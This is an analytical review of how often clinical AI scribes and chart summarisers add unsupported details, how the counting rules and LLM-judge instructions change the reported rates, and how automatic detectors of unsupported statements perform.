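Other products summarise the patient's chart instead of a conversation, and the large makers of record systems now build them into their software. In 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one of these, Epic's IP Insights, across a seven-hospital health system. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

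The researchers split the summaries into single claims and built an automatic detector to check them. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on another five, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. They then ran it on the remaining 671 summaries, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, about seven per summary.

Yesil Science calls these claims fabricated, but the evidence shows only that a detector flagged them. A flagged claim could be a misread dose as easily as an invented appointment. The detector disagreed with the physicians on nine of the 295 test claims. If the same pattern held for the other summaries, the true error rate would be about 8.7% if all nine were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were real errors the detector missed. Five summaries are too few to show which figure is closer to the true rate, or whether the detector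 works equally well on the other 671.

On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the patient's available notes, so the model can receive a sparse record even when the chart is full. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. A clinician who regenerates a summary may well read a different history, though some of that variation may be harmless, since two summaries can select different true facts.

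*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of an earlier Epic tool at UC San Diego in August and September 2024. This tool had a similar limit, for the simpler reason that it used the original GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. One physician complained that this restricted a summary to two notes.

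Ten physicians tried the tool on recent patients' charts and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. Missing information came up 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered. Kahl and colleagues conclude that omissions may be the larger threat.

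They may be right about this tool, but the comments are weak evidence that it rarely invented anything. The physicians wrote down what they noticed, and nobody asked them to trace each sentence to its source. A doctor who knows the patient will notice at once that the transplant assessment is missing, but an invented normal result gives her no reason to comment. In the one example the paper prints under hallucination, the summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve moderate when a cardiology note had called it severe, which is an error in copying recorded information rather than gap-filling.

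### Doctors rating their own drafts

A doctor who has just seen the patient is better placed to recognise invented details, because she knows what happened as well as what the microphone picked up. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts, typically about four hours after the visit. They reported omissions in 64 drafts (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%). They judged that hallucinations in nine drafts could cause serious harm if uncorrected.

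Several of the example drafts filled gaps. One listed a history of osteoporosis with nothing to support it. Another included advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never given. A third mentioned a future referral, when the patient actually had an appointment at a spine clinic.

The 11.5% probably understates how often the scribe added unsupported statements, because the survey defined a hallucination as information that was both undiscussed and inaccurate. Physicians therefore had no reason to report an invention that happened to be true. Inventions that physicians considered harmless are apparently also missing from the 41. Physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 for potential harm, and the advice on substance abuse received a 0, but the published table treats a score of 0 as "no concerns".

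Other features of the pilot could raise or lower the rate. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe early, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested. They also judged the notes from memory, without a recording.

Two smaller hospital reports give evidence on how serious such errors are. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes 19 hallucinations from a 290-bed hospital in Japan. Six were fabrications, and five of those could have affected diagnosis or treatment. Most of the others put real information in the wrong context, and fewer than half of those were as serious. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

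*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that a nursing handover tool in Taiwan sometimes produced an average body temperature that the record did not contain. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required a nurse to confirm each note, but they still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and had the system display the recorded values directly. This works because vital signs already have their own fields in the database, so it would not work for an outcome mentioned only in a letter.

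### What patients and watchdogs report

Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients, began to look into AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. For Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), YouGov polled 4,039 adults, and another 44 people sent in their stories. One of the 44, a healthcare professional, found that her summary listed a diagnosis she did not have, and staff told her it was a typo. Another found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

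A later report, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), describes four of the watchdog's cases, only one of which looks like gap-filling. In that case, the summary included an instruction from the doctor to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In the other three, one scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", so that the patient appeared to have nerve damage, another replaced a drug with one that had a similar name, and a third left out an instruction about a repeat prescription for migraine.

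Complaints can't provide an error rate because nobody knows how many notes they came from. People also have to know about a scribe before they can complain about it. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of anyone using one. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do. The census can't be used to compare them because it includes no notes written by clinicians. Fox and colleagues do cite a comparison by a scribe company, which found hallucinations in 31% of its own notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

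Surveys of doctors can show what share of users report errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* describes an online survey of 1,003 UK general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Of these users, 45 (32%) reported errors often or always, and 20 (14%) reported errors with significant or critical implications. Yet 78 (55%) rated the scribe's notes as better than standard ones. These results are doctors' impressions, and the error figures include only errors that the doctors noticed.

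Official audits can test products directly. The auditor general of Ontario, Canada, found that scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced incorrect, incomplete and hallucinated information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). NHS England's guidance requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and audit their own notes, but Fox and colleagues point out that the guidance sets no standard for measuring that rate.

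A single case can still show that an error reached a real record and what followed. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, Rebecca Green read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor. It said that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. Cockburn (2026), in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*, reported the case for Australia's ABC. Green was receiving compensation for a work injury, and Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, adds that she feared a record of illegal drug use could affect her claim. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter.

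The case can't show how the mushrooms got into the letter. The urologist could not determine this either, though she thought the error came from dictation or transcription. If she had said that some other substance might explain the bleeding, and the software had misheard one word, it would have produced a letter like this one without filling any gaps. The scribe might also have invented the whole explanation. Only a recording or transcript could show which happened.

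Fortune (2025) reported on a patient in London whose AI-written record summary wrongly listed diabetes, suspected heart disease and a hospital address that does not exist. A model can mix up two patients' diagnoses, but a nonexistent address is hard to explain except as invention. The GP practice apparently failed to correct the errors before they went into his record.

Patients are also more likely to notice some invented details than others. Green knew that she didn't take mushrooms, and the claim that she did upset her enough to complain. A woman who reads that her thyroid function "returned to normal" may not know whether anyone repeated the test, and she is less likely to question good news.

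## How the counting rule changes the rate

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, Williams and colleagues found them in 42% of GPT-4's summaries, and the census of AI scribes found errors of some kind in 31.3% of notes. These figures can't be meaningfully ranked because the first counts sentences and the other two count whole documents. A table in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* has the same problem. One study in it found fictitious content in 36% of ChatGPT's notes (4 of 11), and another found 23.6 errors per case, of which 10.5% were additions. That is about 2.5 additions per case, but readers can't tell from the table whether this is better or worse than 36% of notes.

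Readers can see when studies use different denominators, and can sometimes convert one rate to match another. It is harder to see what the checkers counted as an error, and this can affect the rate far more.

### The same errors under two instructions

Fox and colleagues measured the effect on their own census. They drew 115 of the 565 notes, for which Claude Opus 5 had proposed 1,295 errors that it rated important enough to pursue. In the census, Opus 5 had then reviewed each proposed error under an instruction to reject it if there was any defensible reason to. Fox and colleagues repeated this review with the same model, notes, transcripts and settings, and changed only the instruction. The new instruction told Opus 5 to act as an informal reviewer would before signing the note, and to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor or arguable one.

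| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Opus 5 changed its verdict on 902 errors, every time from rejecting to upholding. The average note went from about one upheld error to almost nine. (The 9.3% and 79.0% are shares of the proposed errors, so neither is an error rate for the scribes. The last column is closer to what a hospital would want to know.)

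The rate also depended on the reviewer. GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Opus 5 under the same instruction. Even comparisons between products changed with the counting rule. Under the census's procedure, the share of proposed errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the second instruction, the largest ratio between scribes was 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks.

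The two instructions differ in several ways. Only the first puts the burden of proof on the accusation, dismisses anything immaterial, and excuses both normal documentation conventions and "justified clinical inference". Much of the increase has nothing to do with invention. For example, the share of accusations upheld for text under the wrong heading rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. The experiment therefore shows how much the whole rule matters, but not how much of that effect comes from the clause about inference.

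Fox and colleagues don't regard either figure as the true rate. The clinicians who checked the census accepted even the rejected errors, which suggests that doctors would count more errors than the census did. But doctors also disagree with each other. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

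### Is a reasonable inference a hallucination?

The clause about inference matters most for gap-filling, and *Beyond Literal Summarization* tests something close to it. The paper is from the research group at Augnito, a company that sells clinical documentation software. The researchers had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 consultations and gave the notes to two LLM judges. The first flagged any claim not directly stated in the transcript. The second accepted paraphrases, standard summary phrases and medically reasonable inferences, and could look up terms in a medical knowledge base. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the first judge and 9.1% with the second. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

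(The word "strict" causes confusion here. Fox and colleagues call their first instruction strict because it demands strong evidence of an error, so it lowers the count. A judge that is strict about the source demands strong evidence for the note, which raises the count.)

The paper's best argument is that a note should do more than record what was said. In its main example, a man has had burning stomach pain for three weeks, after meals and at night, and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. Nobody says that he has an ulcer, but the note lists peptic ulcer disease. A clinician would expect the note to include an assessment, and without one the plan would be unexplained. The paper argues that if developers penalise models for such inferences,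 they may get notes that are faithful to the transcript but clinically incomplete.

This is a good argument, but accepting inferences accounts for only part of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1%. The first judge also flagged "emesis" because the transcript has "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient used the brand name Zestril. Few people would call these hallucinations, even if they require every claim to come from the source. Of the ten claims the paper prints from this example that the first judge flagged and the second accepted, five are rewordings of this kind. The paper doesn't separate the effect of accepting inferences from the effects of better synonym handling and the added knowledge base. The near match between the second judge's rate and the human annotators' rate doesn't show that the judge was right, because they could have flagged different claims.

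The dispute is over the other five claims, which include the ulcer, a possible referral to a gastroenterologist, and the phrase "in no acute distress". The second judge accepted that phrase as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The sample note also gives the man's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years of smoking). The transcript gives the number of years he smoked, but not how much he smoked or his age.

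Others draw the line at the source. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts any claim that the input doesn't support, including unsupported inferences about timing or cause. To pass, a claim must be a quotation or a faithful paraphrase. (It must also be medically correct, so a summary that accurately copied an impossible dose from the record could still fail. That mixes faithfulness with truth.)

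Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *ACI-BENCH*, applied a similar rule by hand to a collection of role-played consultations and notes. Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked text in the notes that the conversation didn't support, and software then deleted it. They marked, for example, "in no apparent distress", which is almost the same phrase that the Augnito judge accepted. They also marked the purpose of a shoulder scan, "to evaluate for a possible rotator cuff tear", although it is a sensible inference and useful to the next reader. But they deliberately left in some unsupported details, such as a patient's age, where deleting them would have damaged the note.

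There is a deeper problem with accepting whatever is medically reasonable. A model that fills a gap tends to write the usual outcome or plan, which is also what a reviewer is most likely to find reasonable. Such a rule is therefore most forgiving about the errors that sparse records invite. Both Augnito judges rejected a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but these are easy cases, because nothing about the patient suggests either. (Neither appears in the sample note as printed.)

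### Both rules on the amiodarone summary

The fictional record ends with a slightly raised TSH and the word "recheck". The table applies the two rules to what the fluent summary added. The verdicts in the third column are one interpretation of the Augnito criteria, and another reader might decide some of them differently.

| Added wording | Source only | Reasonable inference | Effect on the next clinician |
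|---|---|---|---|
| The team "monitored" her thyroid function | Flag | Probably allow, as usual care on this drug | Suggests that somebody did the recheck |
| It "returned to normal" | Flag | Flag, because it needs a test the record doesn't mention | Removes the reason to test again |
| She "tolerated treatment well, with no complications" | Flag | Possibly allow, as a standard summary phrase | Plays down the raised TSH and hides how little time the record covers |
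| The team "arranged cardiology follow-up" | Flag | Unclear | May stop the doctor from making a referral |
| "Close monitoring remained important" | Flag | Allow | Little harm, though "remained" implies that monitoring was under way |

Both rules catch the most dangerous addition, but the inference rule may let through "monitored", which is nearly as dangerous. It is unclear whether the cardiology appointment counts, because the Augnito criteria require the judge to flag unmentioned tests, procedures and doses but do not list appointments. Their example of an acceptable addition, "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist", is a suggestion, whereas "arranged" reports that something happened.

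The source-only rule catches everything in the table, but it can also flag sound inferences. Suppose the summary had added, "The raised TSH may be an effect of amiodarone." A rule against unsupported causal inferences would flag this sentence because the record doesn't link the raised TSH to amiodarone, yet the sentence would give the next clinician a reason to repeat the test.

It may work better to separate what the recorded findings could mean from what happened to the patient. A reader can check an interpretation against the drug and the test result in the record, but nothing there can confirm that a second test took place, however likely it was. Wording also matters, because leaving out "likely" can present an inference as an established diagnosis. "Likely peptic ulcer disease" is a fair reading of the man's symptoms, but the Augnito sample note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" before any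 test result is available.

### How doctors' notes fare under the same tests

Notes written by people also contain statements that their sources don't support. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the companion paper to the scribe census, reports an audit of the reference notes in two public collections of consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench. A model compared each note with its transcript, listed the discrepancies, and counted them as material if they could change the patient's understanding or management. All 98 notes had at least one, and the average was 10.7 material discrepancies per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

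Both collections averaged about one material unsupported statement per note (60 in 53 notes and 42 in 45). The figure of seven to eleven discrepancies per note does not show that clinicians invent that many things, because more than half of the material discrepancies were missing facts, and the PriMock57 notes are short by design. A single model audited the notes under a demanding standard.

The two sets of notes also have different origins. For *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022), doctors held remote consultations with actors and then wrote their own notes. One of these notes records "Looks well, not in pain" as an examination finding. The doctor could have formed that impression during the call without saying it aloud, in which case the transcript would not include it.

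An automatic system drafted the ACI-Bench notes, experts rewrote them, and annotators then removed unsupported text. The later audit still found 193 unsupported statements of any severity in 45 of these notes, more than four per note. Some may be details that Yim and colleagues chose to keep, but the two checks evidently used different rules to identify unsupported text.

"Not in the source" can therefore mean different things for a doctor and a model. A doctor who was present may know things that aren't in the transcript, as with the Boston discharge instructions. A model has the text it received and the general medicine it learned in training. It can use that training to say what usually happens to a slightly raised TSH, but not what happened to this woman's. If a model adds a fact about a patient that doesn't follow from its input, it is guessing, even if the guess is right.

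To compare doctors and an AI scribe fairly, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) removed the advantage doctors have from being at the visit. It used recordings of 97 outpatient visits from Suki, the company that makes the scribe. Specialists who had not been at the visits wrote notes from the same recordings, transcripts and background information that the scribe received. Two clinicians then reviewed each pair of notes without knowing which was which, and reported hallucinations in 20% of the specialists' notes and 31% of the scribe's.

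These physicians had no private knowledge of the patient, so that can't explain the 20%. They may have misheard something, added stock phrases out of habit, or made inferences that the reviewers didn't accept. The study can't show which of these happened, because the reviewers only answered yes or no to whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content. As in the University of California pilot, this question misses invented statements that are accurate. The answer would also be the same for a single invented word as for an entirely invented plan.

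The 11-point difference is better evidence than either rate alone, since the same reviewers answered the same question about both kinds of note. But it covers only one product in October 2024, and the 20% reflects the habits of five people, because only one physician per specialty wrote the comparison notes. Several of the researchers worked for Suki, although the result is unfavourable to its product.

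General quality scores can't replace such a comparison. Palm and colleagues found the scribe's notes more thorough than the physicians', but HealthDay reports a study in which AI notes scored lower than human notes in all five test cases, and thoroughness was their weakest point. Invented details may even raise a note's thoroughness score if the rater doesn't check them.

### What a usable rate has to state

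Anyone who publishes a rate should first define what it counts. Fox and colleagues point out that one vendor's published figure for how much information its notes capture, 90.2%, counts missing information as a defect only if it is major or critical. Readers can't tell this from the number alone. For gap-filling, the definition should separate unsupported statements from contradictions and omissions, and specify whether a plausible event counts when the source doesn't record it. The result should be published with the reviewer's exact instruction and a note of who or what the reviewer was.

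The denominator should be the number of gaps, not the number of notes. Otherwise a hospital whose charts have few gaps could report a low rate for a product that fills nearly all of them.

The last requirement is a description of what the model received, what was missing from it, and whether the reviewers checked the summaries against the same text. In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives a model 200 charts that contain a raised TSH and no repeat test, and 30 of the summaries report a repeat result. The gap-filling rate is 15%. If the reviewers also had letters from other clinics that the model never saw, they might find a matching result for ten of those 30 patients and report 10% instead, even though the model guessed just as often.

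## Automatic detection of unsupported statements

Checking summaries by hand takes a lot of time. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians judged 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. The work took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. The paper's sample summary contains 30 claims, so one clinician would need over an hour to check it at that speed. This is too slow to do for every summary, so researchers have tried several ways to automate it.

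### Splitting the summary and checking each statement

VeriFact, software built by Chung and colleagues, splits a summary into statements, which are either whole sentences or "atomic claims" (simple sentences that each express one fact). It splits the patient's notes in the same way and stores the results in a searchable database. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 facts that look relevant, and a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) then checks whether the statement follows from them (an entailment check).

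The model labels a statement "Supported" if the record fully backs it, "Not Supported" if the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" if the record doesn't mention the matter. "Not Addressed" is the closest label to gap-filling. The sample summary attributes a man's intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the notes, staff intubated him for a procedure, so that claim is Not Supported. The summary also mentions vomiting, which the retrieved notes do not, so that claim is Not Addressed.

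According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the VeriFact software agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in the study published in *NEJM AI*, while clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. The preprint reports 92.7% agreement between VeriFact and clinicians, and suggests that the software checks facts better than the average clinician.

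That comparison makes VeriFact look more reliable than it is, because the 88.5% is the agreement between individual clinicians, whereas VeriFact's verdicts were compared with a majority vote, which is less noisy. Two people who each match the majority 94% of the time will agree with each other only about 88% of the time (0.94 × 0.94), if their mistakes are independent. The two figures also use different units. The 88.5% is for atomic claims, on which VeriFact scored 88.8% in the preprint, while VeriFact's 92.7% is for whole sentences. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences, so by the same arithmetic each of them would match the majority about 92% of the time. VeriFact therefore looks about as reliable as one clinician on sentences and somewhat less reliable on atomic claims, which is still impressive for software that runs on an open model from 2024.

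For gap-filling, agreement on unsupported statements matters more than overall agreement, and these statements were a small minority in the model-written summaries. Among atomic claims that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported, agreement between clinicians was 34.0%, and among those that at least one had marked Not Addressed, it was 31.1%. These figures are low partly because of how the claims were selected, since a two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement. But they also suggest that all three clinicians seldom agreed that a claim lacked support.

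VeriFact also had trouble with the third label, Not Addressed, and in one of its best configurations did not apply it to any sentence from the model-written summaries. When it rejected a statement, it tended to choose Not Supported, and its agreement with clinicians improved when Chung and colleagues merged the two labels. Merging them does no harm if the aim is to warn a doctor, but the software could not then count inventions separately from contradictions. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) have since released the final set of 13,070 statements, with verdicts from nine judge models, as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, so others can test whether newer models handle Not Addressed better.

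The same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them and judged them. A judge with the same assumptions as the writer about what usually happens may accept the writer's guesses too readily, much as the judges in Afrasyab's experiment were lenient towards overconfident answers.

Splitting a summary into separate claims can also introduce errors. *FactEHR*, a dataset built from 2,168 clinical notes, documents large differences between models at this step. Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts, while Llama 3 produced fewer and less consistent ones. Chung and colleagues give an example in which a summary lists several tests and then several conditions that the tests ruled out. The model paired them wrongly and produced the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye. A checker that rejects this claim would be penalising the summary for an error made during splitting.

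Sparse records add another difficulty because entries such as "Recheck" are instructions and cannot be true or false. In summaries written by hospital clinicians, 19.8% of sentences made no checkable statement, mostly because they were incomplete or vague, though some were instructions or questions. Having a model rewrite the text as atomic claims cut this to 0.4%. But if the model rewrote "Recheck" as "The team rechecked her TSH" while preparing the database, the invention would be stored as a fact, and the checker would use it to approve the summary. The same would happen if somebody had already copied "returned to normal" into a later note, because VeriFact treats everything in the record as true.

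### The amiodarone summary, statement by statement

The table applies the three labels by hand to the fluent summary of the fictional record.

| Statement | Verdict | How a checker could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She is a 71-year-old woman | Supported | Unlikely to |
| She started amiodarone | Supported | Unlikely to |
| Her palpitations eased within a week | Supported | Unlikely to |
| The team monitored her thyroid function | Not Supported | Could accept the single TSH result as monitoring |
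| Her thyroid function returned to normal | Not Addressed | Could choose Not Supported because the only result is raised, which would still flag it |
| She tolerated treatment well | Not Addressed | Could infer it from the improvement in her palpitations |
| She had no complications | Not Addressed | Could treat silence as support |
| The team arranged cardiology follow-up | Not Addressed | Unlikely to, since nothing in the record resembles it |
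| Close monitoring remained important | No clear verdict | Could drop it or let it pass |

An invented normal test result is the most dangerous kind of invention, but it is among the easier ones to catch. It is a definite claim, and a checker that searches the record for a second test won't find one.

Negative statements such as "no complications" are harder to check. If the record doesn't mention complications, a model might accept the statement because nothing contradicts it, but any invention about an unrecorded event would pass the same test. Min and colleagues found that models often treat missing information as a "no", even when the record covers too little to settle the question. A stricter rule would accept a negative statement only if the record contains a matching negative finding, such as "denies side effects", with an exception for complete lists, such as a full record of the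 drugs given.

A summary's remark that close monitoring "remained important" can't be checked against the record. A tool that splits the summary into claims and keeps only checkable facts would probably discard the remark, which would slightly improve the summary's score. But the remark also presupposes that monitoring was already under way, and this can be checked. The tool would have to write the presupposition out as a separate claim, and an instruction to rewrite each sentence as simple facts may not lead it to do so.

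The faithful summary also poses a problem. It ends by correctly stating that the record contains no repeat result, later visit or outcome, but no single fact in the record supports this statement. A judge can confirm it by reading all of a four-line record, but in a chart with hundreds of notes, 50 retrieved facts cannot show that something is missing from the rest. A checker that requires a supporting fact may therefore flag the statement, and a model rewarded for avoiding flags would learn to leave it out.

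### How strongly a sentence draws on the source

An entailment check examines finished text. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes *ClinTrace*, a method that instead uses the attention weights the summarising model computes as it writes. At each step, these weights control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The method is based on the idea that a faithful sentence should draw heavily on one part of the source, while an invented sentence should draw a little on many parts.

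For each token t that the model writes, Yan and colleagues average the attention on every source token i over all the model's layers and attention heads. Call this average a(t, i). They add it up within each sentence S of the source and keep the largest total:

> c(t) = max over source sentences S of Σ a(t, i), for all tokens i in S

The groundedness score of a generated sentence is the mean of c(t) over its tokens, or the maximum for some models. For example, if a token gives the three sentences of a source total attention of 0.010, 0.004 and 0.002, its c(t) is 0.010. If it gives them 0.006, 0.005 and 0.005, its c(t) is only 0.006, even though its attention to the source as a whole is the same.

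In one published example, a patient has a cough and is worried about exams. The doctor asks about appetite, swallowing and urination, looks at a photograph of the patient's eye, and diagnoses diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance. The model's summary has four sentences:

| Content of the sentence | Score | Supported by the dialogue? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a cough and is worried about exams | 0.025 | Yes |
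| The patient confirms excessive appetite, difficulty swallowing and frequent urination | 0.023 | Partly |
| The doctor looks at the eye image and diagnoses diabetes insipidus | 0.018 | Partly |
| The cough is probably secondary to the underlying condition | 0.015 | No |

The doctor never explains the cough. The last sentence is an invented interpretation, and Yan and colleagues point out that it could lead a clinician to overlook a separate chest problem.

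The example makes the score look more reliable than the evidence supports. It comes from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model for which the score works poorly. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 0.5 is chance. Qwen3-8B's best AUROC was 0.586, using the maximum. The example uses the mean, which gave an AUROC of 0.518.

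Scores also tend to fall as a summary goes on, whether or not the text is faithful, because attention spreads more thinly as the text grows. In a radiology example, a fully supported last sentence scored 0.022, lower than the partly supported second sentence above. The heading "IMPRESSION:" scored higher, at 0.034, although the judge labelled it unsupported. Outcomes and follow-up usually come at the end, so a low score there may mainly reflect their position. A fairer test would compare supported and unsupported sentences at the same place in the summary.

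The score did much better with HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with extra medical training, reaching an AUROC of 0.767. A simple measure of how similar each sentence was to the source text reached 0.764. When Yan and colleagues withheld the lowest-scoring 20% of this model's sentences, the share of faithful sentences among the rest rose from 61.7% to 72.6%. The model had written 3,000 sentences, 1,150 of them unfaithful, so about 490 of the 600 withheld sentences were unfaithful, and about 660 unfaithful ones remained in the text that a clinician would see. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decided which sentences were faithful, and Yan and colleagues checked only a sample of 100 by hand.

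Detection methods that rely on attention will probably also have trouble with gap-filling in particular. A model that invents "returned to normal" may well attend heavily to the line "TSH slightly raised. Recheck." while writing it. High attention to a source sentence indicates what a statement is about, but the source may still not support it.

### Comparing several outputs

If a model is guessing, it may guess differently each time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, tested this on chest X-ray reports. They had a model write one report for an image and then sampled ten more for the same image. A program extracted the findings from each report, marking each as present, absent or uncertain. The uncertainty of a sentence is the average share of its findings that the other reports lack:

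> uncertainty = average over the samples of (1 − share of the sentence's findings that also appear in the sample)

Sentences score from 0, if all their findings appear in all ten samples, to 1, if none of their findings appear in any sample. The method does not require access to the model's internals, so a hospital could in principle use it on a commercial product.

The most uncertain sentence in a report was also the least accurate in 82.9% of cases, but the least uncertain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model generated some fabricated sentences with low uncertainty, and that their method has difficulty detecting them.

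They also tested it on references to earlier scans that the model had never received, which they found by searching for 43 strings that suggest such a reference. As they discarded the most uncertain reports, the share of remaining reports with these references fell, while discarding reports at random made no difference. Uncertainty therefore gives some indication of this kind of gap-filling. The link may be indirect, however, because the most uncertain reports were often poor in other ways (one was nonsensical), and discarding them would remove many sorts of error at once.

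The overall benefit was moderate: rejecting the most uncertain 20% of reports raised GREEN, an automatic accuracy score, by about 10%. Wang and colleagues also used GREEN to measure the uncertainty of whole reports, which probably helps explain why uncertainty and accuracy were fairly closely related (a correlation of −0.53). The correlation was −0.28 when accuracy was instead measured by matching findings.

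Agreement between samples is a poor test of whether a model has invented a likely outcome. Suppose a model writes ten more summaries of the amiodarone record, and eight of them report that the patient's TSH returned to normal. Two of the ten don't, so the statement's uncertainty score is 0.2, which is low enough to suggest that the record supports it. An invented date for the test might appear in only one of the ten and score 0.9. The method should therefore work best on precise inventions, which vary between samples, and worst on the vague, common outcomes that models are most likely to supply when a record stops early.

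### Checking against a graph of the record

A statement about a drug may depend on a prescription in one table, a diagnosis in another and a blood test in a third. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) links these entries in a graph for each patient and divides the work between several model-based agents. One agent retrieves the part of the graph relevant to a sentence and grades the evidence from E1 to E4. E1 is explicit support, and E2 is indirect support, such as long-term use of metformin for the claim that a patient has diabetes. E3 means that nothing supports the sentence, and E4 means that the record contradicts it.

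"Returned to normal" should be rated E3. "The team monitored her thyroid function" might be rated E2 based on the one test, and the system would not flag it because it treats only E3 and E4 as hallucinations.

Ye and colleagues tested the detector on 1,103 sentences from the summaries of 50 patients. It found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it flagged as contradictions were contradictions. Another agent in the same system had created errors for the test by rewriting real statements, for example changing a dose of aspirin from 81 mg to 325 mg or pneumonia to tuberculosis. Such errors are useful for a controlled comparison, and the detector clearly beat two older methods on them. But they are easier to check than a plausible invented ending, because the record contains the right answer. The system also plants some invented events, such as an operation that never took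 place, but the main result concerns contradictions. The F1 score was 0.831 for contradictions alone and 0.823 for contradictions and unsupported statements combined, which does not show how well the detector found unsupported statements by themselves.

A hallucination rate calculated from the detector's flags would be too high for the test set, because the detector flagged about 119 sentences for every 100 that contradicted the record (90.9 / 76.5 = 1.19). In summaries with fewer errors, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags, and the rate would overstate errors by more. The detector's own mistakes affect the rate, so clinicians need to check a sample before anyone relies on it.

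### Why judges miss what is left out

All these methods start from a sentence in the summary. In August 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reported on errors where a sentence is missing. The researchers started with consultation notes, repaired them until they contained every fact on an audited list, and made copies with one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered something in 202.

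They then tried eight versions of an LLM judge, covering every combination of three choices: whether to check only for support or also for completeness, whether to answer yes or no or give a score out of ten, and whether to run the judge once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its correct counterpart, where 0.5 is chance. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Two of the designs showed the same difference when the researchers switched from a GPT model to a Gemini model.

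Even the higher figures are a best case, because a hospital has no correct twin to compare a note with. When the best design had to judge single texts with errors that physicians had labelled, it caught 51.3% of them while flagging 10% of the correct texts. (Those texts came without a source document, so the judge could only look for statements that seemed medically wrong. A well-chosen invention would not.)

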